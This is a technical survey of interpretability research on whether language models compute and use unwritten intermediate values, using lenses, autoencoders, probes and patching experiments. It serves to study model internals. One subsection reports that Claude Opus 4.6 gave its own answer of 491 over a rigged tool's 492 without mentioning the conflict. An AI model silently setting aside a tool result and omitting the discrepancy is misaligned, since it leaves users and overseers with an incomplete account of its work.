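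$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

They then apply the model's output step to the corrected state:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_l\, h^{(l)})\big)$$

The Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens if $J_l$ left every state unchanged. In the earlier logit lens example, the token "168" had the vector $(3, 1)$ and "92" had $(2, 2)$. Suppose the later layers, on average, swap a state's two coordinates. For a middle-layer state of $(2, 1)$, the logit lens gives logits of 7 and 6, so "168" ranks first. The Jacobian lens turns the state into $(1, 2)$, which gives logits of 5 and 6, so "92" ranks first. The Jacobian lens better describes how this state affects the output.

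The average also includes effects on later outputs. A state can score highly for "92" because it makes the model more likely to print 92 later, even if a different token comes next. This makes the lens suitable for finding operands and intermediate values. The tuned lens is less suitable because it is trained to predict the model's next token. In the researchers' comparisons, it often showed the upcoming output in layers where the Jacobian lens showed an intermediate value.

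### Intermediate values in Claude

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, "seven" in still later ones, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last layers. Neither 9 nor 7 is in the prompt, and copying the sentence doesn't require them, so the model must have computed them because of the instruction. But the readings alone don't show that it used the 9 to get the 7.

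The evidence is stronger for "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers with 49. At the last position, 21 became the top token about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer, a check that the earlier Llama 3.2-3B results lacked.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also used the lens to swap one hidden value for another. Each token has its own direction in the lens. If $V$ contains the directions for two tokens, then $c = V^+h$ gives the amounts of each in the state (where $V^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and the swap is

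$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the hidden middle term is "spider". If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and none of "ant", the swap leaves it with 5 units of "ant" and no "spider". The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

Distributed alignment search adjusts its directions until swaps work. The lens's directions come from ordinary text, so a successful swap with the lens is less likely to be an accident. The table shows how often a swap made the expected new answer the top token.

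| Test | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden middle term in 50 two-hop questions | Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same | Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| The same | Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Word in the prompt, in 16 kinds of question | Sonnet 4.5 | 76 of 192 |
| The same, with swaps of double strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 101 of 192 |

In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the middle term, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6", by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the middle term before it has the answer. If the spider swap worked only because the direction for "ant" contained a bit of "6", it would insert the answer directly, and both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

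The second test included countries, months, animals and number words. Countries worked best and number words worst, so the overall success rates are limited evidence about arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the directions the lens finds, or that its code for a number may not match the direction for that number's token. The second explanation would be consistent with a code that spreads each number over several circles.

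### A count that the lens misses

The lens can also miss a number that the model uses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text with a fixed line width and one of three tasks. During each task, they swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. One passage gave these results:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal output | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
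| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| Give the line's length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | At even more positions | F | S |

The pattern held across 11 passages. An exact swap would have changed 46 to 66, so the answer of 65 shows control over the count's rough size but not its exact value. The "S" is a looser test because every number in the sixties starts with that letter.

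In the first task, the model needs an estimate of the line's length to break it correctly, like the estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The lens shows no number during this task, so an empty reading doesn't mean that the model has no count. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe line breaking as automatic processing that bypasses a shared "workspace". They borrow the term from a theory of human consciousness, but the result doesn't depend on that theory.

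The directions that the lens finds explain at most 10% of the variation in the model's states, yet removing the strongest of them strongly affects some tasks. On grade-school math problems, removing them hurt performance much more when Sonnet 4.5 answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning. We would expect this if the model normally keeps intermediate values along these directions and relies on them less once the values are in the text.

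### An outside review

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to publish a review of the work. The reviewer found the arithmetic example particularly convincing because the values appear in the order the calculation requires. But the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the steps may overlap more than they seem to.

The reviewer's main concern is that the lens only approximates the model's own directions. Like the logit lens, it can't show a number such as 22 in a model that splits 22 into two tokens. Averaging Jacobians also produces noisy directions, which the reviewer expects to affect swaps more than readings. Even a perfect list of values wouldn't explain how the model computes one from another.

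The reviewer also worked on a replication in Qwen 3.6 27B, which reproduced several of the findings. For some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle term, so the two terms in those prompts might belong to one broad concept instead of being separate steps. The reviewer concludes that the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them.

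### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of tokens can contain 21 and 42 without showing how they are related. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a state in sentences. Each has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

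- The verbalizer receives a state in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original state.

As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what the state encodes. Training therefore rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. If $z$ is the description of a state $h$ and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction, the loss is

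$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The verbalizer and the reconstructor first train on summaries of the text that produced each state. Without this stage, the verbalizer produces nonsense. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative squared error as its reward.

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average state. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give, so the typical error is about 55% as large ($\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$). A verbalizer could therefore reach these scores and still get numbers wrong. Changing 491 to 492 probably moves a state only slightly, so a verbalizer that gets the topic right and the number wrong may lose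 little reward.

The descriptions contain many false statements. For the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, broad claims about a text's subject were true more often than specific details such as names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several positions were also more reliable. A single mention of a number is therefore weak evidence that the model represents it.

### 491 instead of 492

In one of the paper's examples, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

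The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already computed 491 and was returning to it instead of using the tool's result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not as planning to deceive the user.

An attribution graph for the answer showed features for "ends with 91" at the original problem, before the tool call. When the model answered, it drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the earlier result. The graph added evidence about where the 491 came from and why the model gave it instead of 492.

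This is a clear case of a model using an unstated value that it computed while reading the question. But the graph only estimates influence, and it covers one conversation. A more direct test would replace the stored 491 with another number, such as 481, and check whether the model outputs that number instead. The example also doesn't show how the model calculated 491.

### A test on competition problems

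Independent researchers tested public autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used the 907 competition problems from Greenblatt's filler experiments, with ten as solved examples. The models had to answer immediately, and each verbalizer received only the state at the last position before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description five times, and the researchers took the median grade.

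Gemma solved 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. Each model solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The table shows how often the descriptions revealed something about the models' answers to these 123 problems.

| What the description contains | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
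| The model's answer as the clear favorite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| A hint of a method or value that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Reasoning that leads to it fairly coherently | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions for Qwen were much less useful. One of the best came from Gemma, for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. More often, the descriptions mixed correct values with errors. For a problem in which 12 boys and 3 leaders each need 3 bottles of water, the description included the number of people, 15, and the answer, 45, but also the equation "15 × 4 = 15".

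The first row of the table uses a lenient criterion, since a description counts even if it lists several other possible answers. The verbalizers read states from about two-thirds of the way through the network, where the model may not have computed its final answer yet, so the low figures don't necessarily mean the verbalizers failed. In a rough test with little data, a linear probe at that layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1". The graders also agreed much less about intermediate values than about answers.

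### Why invention remains possible

The researchers checked whether each reconstruction was closer to the real state than the average state over the problems was. For Qwen, the average was closer. Much of Qwen's error was a constant offset. After the researchers corrected for it, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions for the easier problems were closer to the real state than the average was.

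A harder test changed only the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. For all three models, the average state was closer to the actual state than the reconstruction was, so the reconstruction errors were larger than the differences caused by the price. Gemma's reconstructions still reflected the price somewhat, while Qwen's didn't seem to. A verbalizer can therefore capture some information about a number despite a large overall error, but the quality of the reconstructions gives little reason to trust the exact values in its output.

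The verbalizer could also infer the problem from the state and then make up a plausible solution. To test this, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write imitation descriptions from the problem text alone. The best of ten imitations allowed as good a reconstruction as the real description. A single imitation usually did worse, so the real descriptions contain some information that is hard to guess, though it need not be about the calculation. Invention would also explain why the descriptions of right answers contain more reasoning, because it is easier to make up a path to a right answer than to a wrong one.

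Editing the text can't easily settle the matter, as one wrong answer shows. Asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. The researchers removed this mistake from the description, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the outputs to Gemma's state. Gemma then answered 6.

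This is weak evidence that the description had identified the cause of the error. When the researchers made such edits for 65 problems, they corrected 11 answers, and edits taken from a different problem corrected 10. Almost any disturbance of the state may sometimes change a wrong answer to the right one.

### Qwen's multiplication

The post that prompted Batson's patching experiment applied Qwen 2.5 7B's autoencoder to simpler problems. Qwen prints one digit at a time, so each digit has its own description. For 7 × 24 = 168, these descriptions mentioned other products:

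| Next digit | Product in the description |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 |

Each product has the right digit in the right place. Across the problems tested, this was true in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% when the author shuffled the descriptions. The state at layer 20 must therefore contain a lot of information about the next digit. But this doesn't show that Qwen uses these other products to calculate its answer. The verbalizer often gave wrong results for them, and nothing else suggests that Qwen computes them.

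The 90.5% also doesn't show that Qwen has finished the calculation by layer 20. The post's linear probe was much less accurate at that layer. The verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen and can do arithmetic itself, so it may finish the calculation from partial results in the state.

Qwen's mistakes help test whether the verbalizer worked out the answer independently. If it did so correctly, its descriptions should point to the right digit even when Qwen is about to print a wrong one. For the 137 wrong digits tested, the descriptions pointed to Qwen's digit in 88 cases (64%) and to the right digit in only one. The verbalizer is therefore not correcting Qwen's mistakes, but it could be making the same ones itself, since it started with the same weights. Some of the wrong digits also came after an earlier mistake in the same answer, which might have made them easier to predict.

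Editing the descriptions had little effect. The author changed the digit in a description, for example replacing every 6 with a 7, and put the state reconstructed from the edited description into Qwen. The model printed the new digit in only about 5% of cases. Stronger edits usually made its output incoherent before they produced the intended digit.

This failure is only weak evidence against the descriptions, because Batson's patches at layer 20 rarely changed the answer either. An autoencoder trained on layer 24, where the patches did work, would make the editing test more informative, since a failure there would be much harder to blame on the choice of layer.

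## Testing whether a value was computed and used

The verbalizer for Qwen may finish a calculation from partial results, and a linear probe can itself add two copied operands. So successfully reading a value doesn't show that the model computed it or uses it. Shalev Merin proposes separate tests for computation and use, and also shows that ordinary probes often miss numbers that are certainly present.

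### A copied digit that probes miss

The simplest case is a digit copied from the question. Shalev Merin took 77 word problems and made ten versions of each, changing only the last digit of one number (from 30 to 39, for example). Because the versions are otherwise identical, any difference between the model's states at the last prompt token must come from that digit.

One probe decoded the digit from single prompts, the standard method. The other decoded it from minimal pairs, after the average state of the ten versions was subtracted from the state of each. Both were tested on kinds of problem that were not in their training data, where chance accuracy was 10%.

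| Model | Single prompts | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 15–23% | 92–97% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 14–17% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12–14% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13–27% | 85% |

(Ranges cover several depths in the network. The single figures are averages over depths.)

The ordinary probe fails because the digit changes the state much less than the wording of the question does. Suppose the digit adds its own value to one coordinate, while the wording adds anything from −50 to 50. A coordinate of 48 could mean a 3 in a question whose wording adds 45, or an 8 in one whose wording adds 40. Subtracting the average over the ten versions of the question removes the wording's contribution, so a 3 always gives 3 − 4.5 = −1.5.

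More training data helped only partly. With about 45,000 training questions, the best single-prompt probe read the digit correctly 31% of the time in Ouro-2.6B and 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. The minimal-pair probe shows that the digit is present, but it can't decode the digit from a single new prompt because it needs several versions of the same question.

Ordinary probes work when prompts differ only in their numbers. In questions like "What is 247 plus 580?", they read both operands' last digits with at least 96% accuracy. Most research on arithmetic uses prompts like these, so its probes are less likely to miss a number.

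A successful probe is also ambiguous. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a park and varied either their number or their color. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe identified the number with at least 96% accuracy and the color with at least 99%. If the position where the answer begins contains information about even irrelevant words, a probe that finds a sum there may only be detecting information about the operands.

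### From copies to a computed value

A model might be asked, "Maya has 64 stickers, a friend gives her 13 more, and she uses 12. How many are left?" The answer is 65, and a model that answers directly never writes the intermediate value, 77. The tests use last digits, so here they check whether the model's internal state contains the 7 from 4 + 3.

A probe could get the sum by adding copies of the 4 and the 3 itself, even if the model never computed it. The copy ceiling is the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches when its only input is the operands' digits. Only accuracy above this ceiling counts as evidence that the model computed the value. Last digits and remainders tend to have lower ceilings than whole sums because they wrap around, which a linear probe can't reproduce by adding.

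For bare questions like "What is 24 plus 13?", the minimal-pair probe identified the sum's last digit 71% of the time just before Ouro-1.4B answered, compared with a ceiling of 10%. The model had therefore combined the operands in some way, but not necessarily by adding them. In a second study, the difference between the operands was even easier to read than their sum (46 percentage points above its ceiling, compared with 37), although answering the question didn't require it. That study used remainders after division by 5 instead of last digits, because a sum and a difference are either both odd or both even, so a probe could use the last digit of one to help predict the last digit of the other.

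The share swap therefore changes the operation. In a twin problem, the friend takes 13 stickers instead of giving them, so the first step becomes 64 − 13 = 51. If the state contains the result of this step, it should reflect the sum in the first problem and the difference in the second. Shalev Merin removes everything that copies of the inputs can explain and measures what share of the remaining variation the sum and the difference each explain. Let $D_+$ be the sum's share minus the difference's share in addition problems, and $D_-$ the difference's share minus the sum's share in subtraction problems. The score is

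$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

A model that favors differences whatever the question asks will have a higher $D_-$ and a lower $D_+$, and the two effects cancel.

Random mixing of the inputs could still produce a slightly positive score. To find out how large, Shalev Merin simulated 420 sets of states that contained copies and generic mixtures of the inputs, but no computed intermediate value. Dividing the score $I$ by $N$, the average share explained by the result that each problem needs, makes it easier to judge. In the simulations, $I/N$ never exceeded 0.19. The test requires $I/N$ to be at least 0.30 and both $D_+$ and $D_-$ to be positive.

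The copy-controlled clamp tests whether the model uses the value. Suppose that in a partner problem the friend gives Maya 15 stickers, so the sum is 79. If the model uses the sum, replacing the 77 with the partner's 79 should change the answer from 65 to 67. But the directions that carry the sum may also carry the copied 5 from "15". If the swap also transfers that 5, the model could use it to compute 64 + 15, and the answer would change even if the model never used the stored sum. The clamp therefore removes the copied digit's directions from the sum's directions, then swaps the state along what remains, using the same formula as distributed alignment search.

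A value counts as used if the clamp produces the predicted answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a swap along random directions does. It counts as unused if this difference is reliably below 2 points, and results in between are unclear.

### Trying the tests on known cases

Shalev Merin first tested the clamp on cases where the model certainly uses the value. Given "A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2", Qwen2.5-7B writes "B = 5, A = 6". Clamping B just before the model wrote it produced the partner's value in 61% of pairs, while clamping random directions never did. Clamping the state at the written "5" changed A in 81% of pairs. These cases are easy because B is either the next token or already in the text.

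The first version of the operation swap compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference. It failed its check by missing a B that the model was about to write. At that point, probes could read even random functions of the two operands with at least 99% accuracy, as if the state had a separate code for each pair. Probes could read both the sum and the difference almost perfectly, so their accuracy couldn't show which one the model needed.

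The shares of variation still differed, so Shalev Merin switched the test to them and tried the new version on fresh cases. It succeeded in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, with $I/N$ at 0.65 and 0.48. Mistral was a late substitute for a smaller Qwen model that had solved slightly too few problems to qualify. The test gives an unclear result three or more tokens before the model writes B, so an unclear result doesn't show that a value is absent.

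In a harder check, Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city, a task in which the model never writes the country's name. Merin paired each prompt with one about another city. If the first city is Lyon and the second is Osaka, replacing France with Japan inside the model should change the answer from Paris to Tokyo. The table shows how often such replacements, made in three layers between 8 and 16, gave the capital of the second city's country in 1,038 pairs.

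| What the researcher replaced | At the city's name | At the last position |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 85% | 0% |
| The country, with the copy removed | 79% | 0% |
| The copy of the city's name | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

At the last position, a simple readout could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the state there had no effect in the earlier of these layers. The model instead uses the copy of the country at the city's name, where it does the first lookup. By layer 24, the state at the last position does determine the answer, but the model has already looked up the capital by then.

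Other models also have readable values that don't affect the output, such as the birth years an ordinary probe reads in Llama 2 7B. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models predict sequences generated by a process with hidden states. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could accurately read how likely each hidden state was, but even replacing the model's entire internal state at that layer and position didn't steer its prediction.

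To check the tests on an unwritten number, Shalev Merin trained five small transformers from scratch to add or subtract two numbers, look up the result in a fixed table and combine it with a third number. Distributed alignment search located the unwritten first result eight tokens before the answer. The clamp detected its use there in all five networks, with gains of 60 to 98 percentage points. It detected no such use in five control networks trained on a task that didn't need this result.

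The share swap also detected the value in all five networks, but it gave a positive result at later positions too, where the value was readable but the network didn't use it. A positive result is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

### When models compute the steps they write

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) conclude that models compute the answer while writing a chain of thought, rather than already having it and writing the steps only because the format calls for them. They gave nine models problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the models wrote B = 5 and then A = 6.

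In one study, researchers trained a linear probe for each variable at every layer and position, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with them. They counted a value as computed once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracy before the written steps was 50.5% for variable B and 17.9% for variable A. During the steps, both reached about 100%. Patching in states from other problems strongly affected the answer when done at the written steps, but had little effect when done in the question.

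The 50.5% is hard to interpret because it could come from a partly computed B or from traces of 2 and 3. The patching results are also less decisive than they look, because Kudo and colleagues kept the earlier written steps fixed when they patched the question. The model could still take the numbers it needed from those steps.

Shalev Merin repeated the task in Qwen2.5-7B and found that weaker tests would have suggested that the model had B early. Before the written steps, the state combined the operands well beyond the copy ceiling. In a shorter format, a clamp that left the copied digit in place changed the written B in 30% of pairs, but only in 2% once the copy was removed. Clamping the copied digit's directions alone changed B in 96%. The share swap gave an unclear result, so these tests don't establish whether the model has B before it starts writing.

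The results are clearer when the model answers directly. If it computes B at B's equation and passes it on through the rest of the prompt, the positions between that equation and the answer should carry it. Shalev Merin replaced the whole state at all five of these positions, in every layer, and used two kinds of pairs:

- Pairs with equal answers, such as 1 + (3 + 2) and 2 + (3 + 1), which both give 6. If the replaced states carry B, the first problem receives a B of 4 and its answer becomes 1 + 4 = 5, which neither problem gives normally.
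- Pairs with different answers, such as 1 + (3 + 2) and 1 + (3 + 1). Here the answer should change from 6 to 5 if the states carry either B or the finished answer.

| States replaced | Equal answers | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five positions after B's equation | 0.2–0.3% | 8% |
| The operand that differs | 88–90% | Over 99% |

(The percentages show how often the answer changed as predicted. The model had answered both problems in each pair correctly.)

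So in these problems Qwen doesn't carry B alone past its equation, which supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion. But the pairs with equal answers can't show whether the model carries a finished answer, because the answer is 6 in both problems. The 8% for the other pairs is too high to rule out that the model weakly carries the answer, or B combined with the other operand, but it is below the 10% that Shalev Merin had required for a positive result. In a later analysis, most of the effect came from the "=" just before the answer. If this symbol counts as part of the model's output, as it does in the original format, even the 8% fits Kudo and colleagues' conclusion.

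The operands' positions affected the answer until about layer 23 of 28, so Qwen seems to complete the calculation in late layers at the end of the prompt, as Llama-3-8B can for three-number sums. But with such small numbers, Qwen might have memorized the result for each combination of operands, so it may never compute B as a separate step.

These results also show that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of where a model uses a value. At the question mark, an ordinary probe read B correctly up to 58% of the time, but replacing the state there had essentially no effect on the answer.

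### Intermediate values in looped models

Looped models seem like a good place to look for calculation steps that a model doesn't write out, because each pass through the layers might do one step. Ouro, an example in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), runs its 48 layers four times per token.

An early study, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found little evidence that Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats four of its layers, computes intermediate values before the final answer. If Huginn solved 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the 6 should appear before the 7. On 67 problems that it solved, both numbers rose quickly in rank during the early rounds of repetition, and the final answer generally ranked higher from the start. Going from 4 to 32 rounds raised Huginn's accuracy on grade-school math problems only from 3.1% to 4.9%, compared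 with 24.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Lu and colleagues caution that their tools could have missed subtler steps. Ordinary probes' failure to detect copied digits supports this caution.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports some gradual progress in Ouro. For 47 + 38 = 85, "eighty" was readable with the lens at the end of the second round, but the answer didn't settle until the fourth. Ouro rebuilds much of its content in each round, so an edit lasts only if the researcher repeats it in all the remaining rounds. Huginn's content stays readable for longer, but only because the model receives the encoded question again in every round. When Wang and Reid replaced this encoding with another question's partway through, Huginn's answer changed to that of the new question in every test.

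Shalev Merin tested Ouro-1.4B on problems like Maya's, at the point where the model has the "6" of 65 and is about to write the "5". The table shows how much of the variation the sum and the difference explained after the copies and the answer were removed.

| First step | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Subtraction | 0.1% | 0.8% |

From these rounded figures, $D_+$ is 0.2, $D_-$ is 0.7, $I$ is 0.45 and $N$ is 0.7. The ratio is about 0.64 (0.63 before rounding), well above the required 0.30. The result also held after removing the carry and borrow, which depend on the operation and could have caused it. But the signal is faint, since a value explained only 11% to 15% of the remaining variation when Qwen or Mistral was about to write it.

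The signal could also arise if Ouro found the answer some other way and then combined it with a copy of the last number. In Maya's problem, the answer ends in 5 and the last number ends in 2, and 5 + 2 gives 7, the last digit of the intermediate sum. Both explanations predict the same last digit, so no probe for that digit can tell them apart.

Looking for the 77 before the model has read the 12 would avoid this problem. The share swap gave an unclear result at the end of the sentence about the friend. It would probably have detected a running total as strong as the later signal, but it could have missed a weaker one. Replacing the whole state at the end of that sentence didn't change the answer, while replacing the second number at its own position changed it in 91% of pairs. Ouro therefore reads that number directly from its position, as Qwen does with its operands.

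It is also unresolved whether Ouro uses the later signal. Later rounds undo a single early edit, so Shalev Merin clamped the sum at the end of the first three rounds. Clamping the sum changed the written digit as predicted in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for clamping random directions and 91% for clamping the answer itself. Under the original rule, the sum counted as unused because clamping the difference worked about as often. But this comparison often failed to detect values that the small transformers did use. Compared with random directions alone, the effect is slightly above zero but too small to count as use.

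Some models feed internal states back in place of written steps, and an intermediate value that can be read from these states might not be used to compute the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, CODI, with a control that had fixed, learned tokens instead of these states. The logit lens found correct intermediate results more often in the control, but the control depended less on the positions where they appeared. Removing those positions lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems from 26.4% to 21.4% in the control and from 41.8% to 25.6% in CODI.

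### What the tests can miss

The largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters, and the arithmetic problems were short, with two steps each. The share swap also gave one false positive in 270 further simulations with no intermediate value.

The clamp can miss a value that the model uses, because removing the copied operands may also remove most of the value. In Shalev Merin's tests on the five small transformers, the clamp detected the value's use in three networks when the removal left only 26% to 44% of the value's directions. In a fourth, it labeled the value unused, although a clamp without the removal changed 97% of the answers. For Qwen's direct answers, the removal left 35% to 54%, so the clamp's failure to detect use of B there means little. Replacing whole states at five positions doesn't have this weakness.

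Faint signals are a separate difficulty. Shalev Merin added noise to the data used to find the value's directions until the signal was as weak as Ouro's, and a clamp of the kind used on Ouro still worked in all five small transformers. But those networks still stored the value clearly, and a model that stores it only faintly might behave differently. The clamp would also miss a value stored outside the directions it covers or at a position where it isn't applied.

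None of the numbers in these tests came from the model's memory. Gao's cube question would be a good next case, because the model has to recall Euler's age at death, 76, before it can add 6 to get 82, the atomic number of lead. For the share swap, a twin question could subtract the 6 instead, giving 70, the atomic number of ytterbium. For the clamp, a partner question could ask about someone who died at 73, making the sum 79. If the model uses the sum, replacing 82 with 79 should change its answer from lead to gold, even after the directions that carry the recalled ages are removed.
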